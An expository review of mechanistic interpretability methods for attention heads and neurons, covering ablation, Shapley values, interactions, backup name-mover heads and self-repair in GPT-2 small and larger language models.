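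Harmful components also make the sign of an interaction hard to interpret. Head 10.7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so erasing it raises the logit difference by 1.249. Erasing head 8.6, which helps later heads avoid the repeated name, lowers the difference by 1.214. The interaction between the two heads is positive, at 0.630, because head 10.7 depends on head 8.6 and does only half as much harm without it. The heads are not redundant, since neither can replace the other. A positive interaction is therefore evidence of redundancy only if both components help.

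### The limits of one number per pair

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed score for a pair cannot show how the pair works together. Its example is a three-input exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. When random values replace the erased inputs, the average output is ½ unless all three inputs are intact. The paper proves that some standard pair scores are then zero for every pair, while others are ¼ or −¼ depending on the output.

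They propose instead to describe each unit by three numbers. Uniqueness is the unit's smallest marginal contribution to any set, redundancy is its contribution alone minus its uniqueness, and synergy is its largest marginal contribution minus its contribution alone. If the payoff is the reduction in squared error, each input of the exclusive-or has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy ½.

Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem covers this example and is not a universal impossibility result. The example is also fairly easy to handle without the new scores. The interaction is entirely three-way, so a score for the triple would show it. Erasing any one input also lowers the squared-error payoff by ½.

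The majority payoff supports their argument better. A pair's interaction is 1 with the third unit intact and −1 with it erased, so the Shapley interaction index, which averages over these settings, is zero. All three units appear irrelevant in both single-unit tests, and every pair appears additive. However, the three numbers per unit are 0, 0 and 1, the same as for an AND of three, even though no unit of a majority is necessary. Aghilar and colleagues' separate scores for pairs, which record the largest synergy and the largest redundancy in any setting, are needed to tell the two apart. Both scores are 1 for the majority, while the AND has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0.

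They also applied the method to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the name task, measuring the payoff of all 1,024 subsets with mean erasure. Head 9.9 contributed −0.052 when the other nine were erased, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 for the same head. The two experiments use different stand-ins and erase different sets of heads, but most of the gap probably arises because head 9.9 depends on earlier heads. Denoising supplies the output that head 9.9 computed with their help. When those heads are erased, head 9.9 computes its output without the information about which name to copy.

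Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. But their patching score measures a head's contribution with the other nine erased, so the conclusion doesn't extend to noising. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising experiment, the same heads ranked 12th, 10th and 7th out of 144.

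## GPT-2 small: heads that take over when others are removed

When researchers noise head 9.9 of GPT-2 small on the name task, other heads make up for most of the loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) came across these heads when they erased three heads that seemed essential and the model could still do the task.

### The name-mover circuit

On the name task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

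One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John". Three of those later heads, called name movers (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0), then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

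To check that the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names directly through each head's weights. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, attend to the same name but lower its logit. With the sign of their output reversed, they pass the copying test 98% of the time.

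### Erasing the name movers

Wang and colleagues used mean erasure, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. In the task's own sentences, one name always occurs twice, so if they had averaged over those, the average output of a head that signals repetition would still have contained that signal. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammatical information that a head normally carries.

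To check whether they had missed any name movers, they erased the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured the direct effect of each remaining head, meaning the effect of its output on the logits when the outputs of all other heads stay fixed. Several heads that had contributed little in the intact model were now the main source of the correct answer. The negative name movers opposed the correct name less than before, and head 10.7 even supported it.

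These changes offset part of the loss, an example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to compensate because its training randomly disabled parts of the network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead attributes the effect to heads that already work against the name movers in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues called eight heads "backup name movers" because they had no other known role and their direct effect after the erasure exceeded 2%. They describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary. Four of the heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to the giver's name.

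A circuit can omit all these backups and still perform about as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backups or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The circuit did much worse than the model only when they erased the same heads from both.

They also erased heads one after another from the 26-head circuit, with all the heads outside it already erased. The logit difference started at 2.62.

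| Head erased | Group | Logit difference afterwards | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.26 | 0.36 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 1.91 | 0.35 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 2.11 | −0.20 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Backup | 0.81 | 0.14 |

If the circuit's 26 heads are the players, the losses in the last column are the credits these nine heads receive in one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over. In this order, the six backups get about two and a half times as much credit as the three name movers, at least partly because the name movers are erased first. An order that erased the backups first would probably favour the name movers.

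Head 9.6 gets negative credit because erasing it after the other two name movers improved the result. Aghilar and colleagues also found, in their experiment on ten heads of the same model, that the effect of head 9.6 depends heavily on which other heads are intact. Its contribution ranged from −1.214 to 0.191 across the 512 possible sets of the other nine heads.

### Name movers and backups as two players

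*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the compensation in more detail, using zero erasure and a single template. Erasing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The paper also recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers erased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
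| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, and Gong and colleagues focus on this increase. But the other 133 heads make up for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. Their net contribution is against the correct name in the intact model and in favor of it after the erasure. These heads include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change, since Wang and colleagues saw both become less negative.

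The backups already contribute 0.567 in the intact model, and their outputs grow by about 3%, 8% and 15% on average when one, two and three name movers are erased. To test whether this growth matters, Gong and colleagues erased the name movers and froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had added, presumably because other heads compensated for the freezing as well.

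Erasing the name movers and the backups together lowers the logit difference by 1.30. Gong and colleagues describe this as 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Their appendix shows that the sum runs over the eleven heads and not over the two groups:

| Heads erased | Sum of the heads' LOO scores | Damage from erasing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
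| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The two group damages add up to 0.58, so the joint damage is about 2.2 times that. For a random set of the same size, the damages were roughly additive.

These figures are all one needs to treat the groups as two players, $P$ for the name movers and $B$ for the backups. All other heads stay intact throughout, and the payoff is zero when both groups are erased, which corresponds to a logit difference of 1.27. The LOO scores are 0.28 and 0.30, and the interaction is

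$$I(P,B)=1.30-0.28-0.30=0.72.$$

Each group's Shapley value is its LOO score plus half of this:

$$\phi_P=0.28+0.36=0.64,\qquad \phi_B=0.30+0.36=0.66.$$

The Shapley values add up to the full 1.30, while the LOO scores add up to less than half of that. The payoff is 1.00 with only the name movers intact and 1.02 with only the backups intact. The two groups are therefore close to an OR gate, although each also adds about 0.3 that the other cannot replace.

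Neither score shows which group is the backup. The name movers contribute more than four times as much as the backups to the intact model's answer, yet the backups score 0.02 higher on both measures, a difference too small to mean anything given how much the results vary between samples of prompts. Both scores use only the model's final output, which is nearly the same whichever group one erases. To see which group normally contributes more, one has to look at the heads inside the intact model.

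The redundancy is between the groups. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate damages, so the interactions inside the groups are negative on balance. Once the name movers are erased, the backups are redundant with each other as well. The average damage from erasing a single backup rises from 0.046 to 0.102, which sums to about 0.82 for all eight, while erasing them together increases the damage by $1.30-0.28=1.02$.

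Treating the negative name movers as part of the fixed background leaves out another interaction. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) used mean erasure on all three groups, 13 heads in total. A model that gave each head a fixed effect, fitted to 160 combinations of erased heads, predicted the average damage from 320 new combinations with a mean error of 0.486. A model that counted the erased heads in each group and added the interactions between groups reduced the error to 0.395. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers was enough for this improvement, and adding the two that involved the backups did not reduce the error further. Erramilli cautions that the result does not single out one pair of groups as the explanation, so it doesn't show that the backups are unimportant. But it fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which much of the compensation came from outside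 the backup group.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

The backups in GPT-2 small have some effect even when the name movers are intact. Proposition 1 in Gong and colleagues' paper states that a backup with no such effect can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that uses only the head's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of erasing the head alone.

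The proof constructs an example. Let $q$ be 1 when the name movers are intact and 0 when they are erased. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have an activation of 1, which erasure sets to 0. The output is a fixed base plus a vector $w$ multiplied by

$$q+(1-q)\,a_b,$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation. The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula at all.

When the name movers are intact, $q=1$ and the expression equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Erasing the backup head or slightly changing its activation therefore has no effect, and its gradient is zero. The irrelevant head has the same activation, and its gradient and erasure effect are also zero. When the name movers are erased, $q=0$ and the expression equals $a_b$, so erasing the backup head now removes $w$ from the output, while erasing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

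The expression is an OR gate whose inputs are the name movers and the backup. If $w$ raises the logit difference by 1, the Shapley values are ½ for the name movers as a group, ½ for the backup and 0 for the irrelevant head, which is a null player. The backup and the irrelevant head get different values because Shapley values also use payoffs measured with the name movers erased.

The proposition covers only three measurements per head, so other measurements of an intact model may still provide evidence about its backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to the recipient's name. This ranking separated the backups from other heads very well without any erasure, but it requires knowing what a name mover does, and attention alone cannot prove that a head would take over.

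### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, erases each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model without the name movers. A head scores highly if erasing it has a much larger effect the second time. If $z_M$ is the list of logits with the heads in $M$ erased and $S$ is the set of name movers, the score of head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}\!\left(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right)-\mathcal{E}\!\left(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

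$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the model's probabilities, and $\mathcal{E}$ correctly gives it a size of zero. The score uses all the logits, so computing it does not require knowing the correct answer.

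Proposition 2 relates the change in a head's effect to interactions. It applies to each logit separately, and so also to the logit difference, for which one can write it in terms of damage. The damage from erasing a set is the sum of the interactions $I(T)$ of all its nonempty subsets. Erasing $u$ after $S$ does an extra damage of $\delta(S\cup\{u\})-\delta(S)$. Every interaction that does not involve $u$ occurs in both terms and cancels, which leaves

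$$\delta(S\cup\{u\})-\delta(S)=\delta(u)+\sum_{\emptyset\ne R\subseteq S} I(R\cup\{u\}).$$

The damage from erasing $u$ therefore rises by the sum of all $u$'s interactions with members of $S$. One backup and three name movers have seven such interactions: three with a single name mover, three with two of them and one with all three. Two measurements are enough to find the total, without working out each term. The two-player game has only one interaction, 0.72, so the damage from erasing the backups rises by that amount, from 0.30 to 1.02.

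The score compares the sizes of two effects and ignores their directions, so it is not the same as this sum. If erasing a head changes the logits by some amount in the intact model and by the opposite amount once the name movers are removed, the head scores zero despite a large interaction. This could matter for a head like 10.7, whose direct effect changed sign in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The interactions can also cancel each other within the sum.

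### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight documented backups ranked. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Score used for the ranking | AUC |
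|---|---|
| Effect of erasing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score for the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of erasing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Increase from the first effect to the later one (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the later effect to the first | 0.984 |

The effect of erasing a head alone is a LOO measurement, although here it is the size of the change in all logits instead of the drop in the logit difference. It does little better than chance at identifying the heads that take over. Measuring each head's effect only after erasing the name movers helps less than one might expect, because heads that matter in both conditions still rank highly. Subtracting the effect measured with the name movers intact removes those heads from the top of the ranking.

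The size of the gap depends on what replaces an erased head's output. With mean erasure, the AUC is 0.753 for single erasures and 0.974 for conditional co-ablation, so part of the poor result for single erasures comes from replacing outputs with zero.

The top of the ranking is also less accurate than one might expect from an AUC of 0.941. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups, and the top 20 contain six. These mismatches need not be mistakes, since Wang and colleagues chose the eight documented backups with a cut-off. When Gong and colleagues erased the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But a large drop alone doesn't identify backups. Freezing the top eight heads from the best gradient-based score lowered the logit difference by 1.36,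 though none of them was a documented backup.

This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by erasing the name movers. A method that does the same has an advantage over one that examines only the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without erasing the name movers. They looked for heads that attend to the recipient's name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, three of which were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single erasures. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on how Wang and colleagues chose their list.

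The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in average layer, damage when erased and size of the resulting change in the logits. Erasing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

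The method is much weaker at predicting how much an individual head compensates. For each candidate head, Gong and colleagues erased the name movers, froze only that head and recorded the further loss. The rank correlation between this loss and the conditional score averaged 0.204 over three templates. It averaged 0.123 over four kinds of removed heads, including name movers.

### Supplying the removed set or averaging over all sets

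Conditional co-ablation requires knowing in advance which set of heads to remove. On the name task, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. Gong and colleagues treat finding such a set as a separate problem, but their results suggest that it need not be complete. Supplying only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, as good as supplying all three. Adding unrelated heads to the full set, however, lowered the AUC to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four.

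Shapley values require no such choice, because they average over every set, but they take more runs. Scoring all 141 candidates by conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact one. Computing exact Shapley values for the three name movers and eight backups, with the other heads left intact, would take 2,048. That is still practical, since Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 subsets of their ten heads in about 21 minutes on one CPU. But none of those ten heads was a backup, so their measurements cannot show how Shapley values would divide credit between name movers and backups. Choosing the eleven heads would also require already knowing the circuit, and computing exact values for all 144 heads is infeasible.

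By Proposition 2, the rise in a head's damage counts only its interactions with the removed set, and counts them in full. The Shapley value includes the head's interactions with every other unit, but divides each one equally among the units involved. It therefore gives a backup head credit without identifying which heads it backs up.

Erasing the average backup head does 0.046 damage in the intact model and 0.102 after the name movers have been erased. In a game with two players, the head and the name movers as a group, the head's Shapley value is the mean of these two measurements, 0.074, and the rise is their difference, 0.056. A head whose erasure does 0.074 damage in both conditions has the same Shapley value but no rise, so it is not a backup for the name movers.

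## Larger language models: removing components singly and in groups

In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed many attention heads from trained translation models and from BERT with little effect on overall performance. A small drop in performance can mean that a head contributed little or that other components compensated for its removal. To tell which, one has to measure what the other components do after the removal.

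### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) erased whole layers of attention heads or neurons, one layer at a time, in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced each erased layer's outputs with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and the payoff was the logit of the model's top answer.

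For each layer, they compared the damage from erasing it with its direct effect on that logit, with all other outputs held fixed. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because erasing a layer removes its direct effect and also deprives later layers of its information.

Two changes in later layers explain the difference. When McGrath and colleagues erased attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The second change was that late layers of neurons, which lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less when an attention layer that raises it was erased. In the middle of the network, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular at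 layer 23, where a straight-line fit to the erased layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate for missing components because its training randomly disabled parts of the network. This cannot explain compensation in the Chinchilla model, which was not trained that way. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates occasionally break a component, which would make robustness useful, but they call this conjecture.

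### Single heads and rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, erased individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one task. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is erased. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and erasing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

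Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

One of the causes they found involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. A head that supports the prediction usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, so erasing it makes the vector shorter, and the division then magnifies what is left. Suppose the correct logit is $\ell$, the head's direct effect is $d$, the stand-in has no direct effect, and the vector was $r$ times as large before the erasure as after it. The logit then changes by

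$$(r-1)\,\ell-r\,d.$$

If the original logit is $\ell=10$, the head's direct effect is $d=0.5$ and the rescaling factor is $r=1.02$, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. With $r=1.06$, the logit rises by 0.07. On average, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

Some of the remaining self-repair comes from a small number of neurons that oppose the head. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, a single neuron often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. These neurons vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

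### Weaker opposition or a backup

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component $P$ that raises a logit by 1 and a later component that reads $P$'s output and lowers the logit by 0.7. Erasing $P$ also removes the 0.7 reduction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A backup component that adds nothing while $P$ is intact and 0.7 when $P$ is erased would produce the same drop.

| Other component | Payoff of $P$ alone | Payoff of the other alone | Payoff of both | LOO scores ($P$, other) | Shapley values ($P$, other) |
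|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3, −0.7 | 0.65, −0.35 |
| Backup | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3, 0 | 0.65, 0.35 |

$P$'s LOO score, its Shapley value and the interaction of 0.7 are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires scoring the other component as well. The opponent has negative values for both scores, while the backup has a LOO score of zero and a positive Shapley value.

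Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backups might exist because of "iterative inference". On this hypothesis, the current vector is a draft of the answer, and each layer refines it. If an early head fails to do a job, a later head that can do the same job does it because it is still undone. In support, they found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small start to copy names when given the input that normally goes to the name movers. However, heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to benefit from self-repair, which may mean that some jobs have only one set of heads.

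### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that the components that seem to compensate were already working against the erased one, and erasing it only removes that opposition. An ordinary erasure can't test this because it compares only two states of the model, so a component that switches on when another is erased can look the same as one that responds in proportion to how much of the other is removed.

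They therefore weakened the signal in steps. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. The payoff was the margin, which is the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin. Let $a_0$ be a core neuron's activation on the prompt, $a'$ its activation on the twin, and $m$ the midpoint between them. They describe any replacement value $a$ by a "dose"

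$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-a)}{a'-a_0}.$$

The intact model has $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0$ the neuron carries no information about the verdict, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has its twin's value.

At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed, by replacing its activation with its value on the twin and recording the loss of margin. The straight-line law is

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

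where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution depends on the core's signal. They call $r$ a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is −0.404 on true statements and the slope is −0.399. The neuron takes 0.80 off the margin in the intact model, 0.40 at $\lambda=0$ and almost nothing at $\lambda=-1$. Someone who compared only the first two states would record 0.40 of compensation, although the neuron opposes the right verdict in both.

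Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, mostly single neurons, that lie after the core and promote or suppress words related to truth. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at ½ and −½, depending on the model. The weights alone roughly predicted the size of a slope. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector, though this alignment did not predict the sign.

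Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name-mover circuit of GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.886, while the slopes of the five backups among the seven added up to only −0.305. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups supplied less than half of the compensation. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when Ahmad and colleagues fixed head 10.7 along with the core.

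The results are stronger evidence that the response is gradual than that it is linear. At doses of ½ and −½, which lie between the fitted points, a parabola through those points had about one sixth of the straight line's squared error. Beyond $\lambda=-1$, the responses level off.

A negative slope also doesn't show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. One of the seven heads, 10.0, is a name mover that raises the correct name's logit there. The hypothetical backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would also have a negative slope. If the name movers' signal $q$ could fall gradually from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution would be $1-q$, which is zero in the intact model and rises linearly as $q$ falls. Evidence of such opposition therefore has to come from the component's contribution at $\lambda=1$, as it does for the Mistral neuron.

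Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out components that become active only after an erasure. Their main experiments cover a single task, and they chose the directions for their vocabulary, so other components may have a different mix of counterweights and relays. I think they show that released opposition is common, but not that it explains all self-repair.

### How much signal each stand-in removes

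The dose also lets us compare zero, mean and resample erasure, since each corresponds to a value of $\lambda$. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of $\lambda$. The neuron's LOO score is then $1-\lambda$.

| Stand-in | Dose, true statement | LOO score | Dose, false statement | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
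| Zero | −2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean of the two (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled, same verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled, opposite verdict | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

On the false statement, zero is even further from the "true" activation than the neuron's normal value of 1. Zero erasure therefore strengthens the signal and makes the neuron seem harmful. A resampled value either changes nothing or reverses the signal completely. All three methods give an average score of 1 here, but only because the margin is linear in the dose. Real responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1, so the averages can differ too.

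Mean erasure is not always neutral. When a neuron's two activations are close together, even a stand-in near their midpoint can produce a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of magnitude up to 5.1. When they applied mean erasure to the two name movers, the median dose was close to zero for both, but individual doses fell outside −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9.

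Each stand-in thus defines a different payoff, with its own LOO scores and Shapley values. Measured self-repair also depends on the stand-in. For the Mistral neuron, self-repair is 0.40 at a dose of 0, 0.80 if the core's stand-in comes from a statement with the opposite verdict, and zero if the stand-in leaves the core's activation unchanged.

Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda erased head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final vector became smaller on 91% of these tokens with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling, but they replaced one natural activation with another, which does not necessarily shrink the vector.

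### Flipped answers and lost margins

The output measure matters as much as the stand-in for the removed component. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five image question-answering models pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. They set selected heads to zero only in cases where the model had correctly answered from memory, and counted how often the answer changed to the color in the picture.

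| Model | Heads in the group | Answers flipped by erasing the group | Answers flipped by the most effective single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

The same erasures flipped at most 7.5% of answers when the question was about the object's color in the picture, so the heads matter specifically for answering from memory.

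In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the group of heads was erased did not flip when any one of those heads was erased alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Lietzow and colleagues use these figures to measure redundancy, but they also found that erasing single heads lowered the margin of the remembered answer by 0.2 to 1.7. Erasing one head can therefore fail to flip an answer even when no other head backs it up.

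Suppose two heads each add 1 to a margin, and the answer is correct if the margin exceeds 0. The margin is 2 with both heads, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. It is additive, so each head has a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value of 1. But correctness is an OR, because the answer is correct whenever at least one head is intact. The table adds two measures between margin and correctness, assuming the model chooses between only two answers.

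| Output measure | Payoff, one head | Payoff, both heads | LOO score | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.194 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.081 |
| Correct or not | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Only the margin shows that the heads work independently. The other measures level off as the answer becomes more certain, so the second head seems to add less than the first. The result also depends on the threshold for correctness. If the margin had to exceed 1, correctness would be an AND, requiring both heads. With three such heads, it would be the majority payoff, and noising or denoising any single head would not change it.

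Some of the apparent redundancy in Qwen-VL 7B therefore probably comes from counting only flips. To find out how much, one would compare the margin lost by erasing all 21 heads with the sum of the margins lost by erasing each alone.

Accuracy is even less informative when a model gets nearly everything right or wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on copying a word from earlier in the prompt and on simple addition. Its accuracy was 99.5% on copying and 0% on addition, which no erasure could lower. On the copying task, the average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, so erasing a head could greatly change the model's confidence without changing its top answer.

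A head's LOO score also depends on which tokens one scores. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the answer tokens are almost certain, and erasing a head hardly changes their probability. A head can therefore be essential to the reasoning and still have a LOO score close to zero on these tokens.

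To see whether this affects decisions, Mishra removed the 40 lowest-scoring of the 336 heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 percentage points higher when the scores came from the reasoning tokens than when they came from the answer tokens. In a second model of the same size, with 44 heads removed, the difference was 32.2 points. Results for two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show whether the choice of tokens mattered.

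### Joint damage below the sum

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, erased pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B while the model played characters who agree too readily with others. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. They divided the damage from erasing both heads together by the sum of the damages from erasing each alone, and called pairs with a low ratio redundant and pairs with a high ratio synergistic.

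| Pair of heads | Joint damage | Sum of separate damages | Ratio | Label in the paper | Joint damage minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.235 | Strongly redundant | −0.015 |
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic | 0.014 |

These labels are reversed for damage, because removing both heads of a redundant pair does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. They would be correct for the payoff gained by restoring heads to a model with all its heads removed.

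However, swapping the labels doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that erasing head 22.11 alone causes damage of 0.011, more than erasing the pair. Erasing 22.10 as well must therefore undo much of the change.

KL divergence can't show this directly because it measures the size of a change, not its direction. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose the effects of erasing two heads add up in the logits. If both erasures cause the same change, erasing both heads doubles that change and quadruples the divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. If the changes are unrelated, the ratio is 1, and if they are opposite, it is 0. Both ratios in the table are between 0 and 2, so neither is evidence that the heads interact in their effect on the logits. A clearly redundant pair would have a ratio well above 2.

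The same applies to a larger group in the paper. Erasing the six highest-priority heads together caused damage of 0.006, while the damages from erasing them separately add up to 0.032. Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for each other, but opposite effects that cancel would explain the figures better. A signed payoff, such as a logit difference, would help show which explanation is right.

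### Effects too small to measure

For single neurons, the score may be smaller than the error in measuring it. Mishra's reasoning model has 250,880 neurons. Erasing one changed the average loss on the reasoning tokens by a median of 0.000024, while a sham change no larger than a rounding error changed it by about 0.0001. Scores this small can't show whether a neuron is a null player, has a backup or makes a tiny contribution.

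Mishra computed the scores separately on two halves of the data to check whether they were reproducible. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. Attention heads are much larger units, and Mishra considers them large enough to score individually.

Erasing a whole group of 100 neurons increased the loss for 45 of the 50 groups tested. But the sum of the single-neuron effects was negative for all 50, which would imply that erasing any of the groups lowers the loss. Mishra concludes that the individual effects cancel, but cancellation alone can't explain this mismatch, because the sum already includes each effect's sign.

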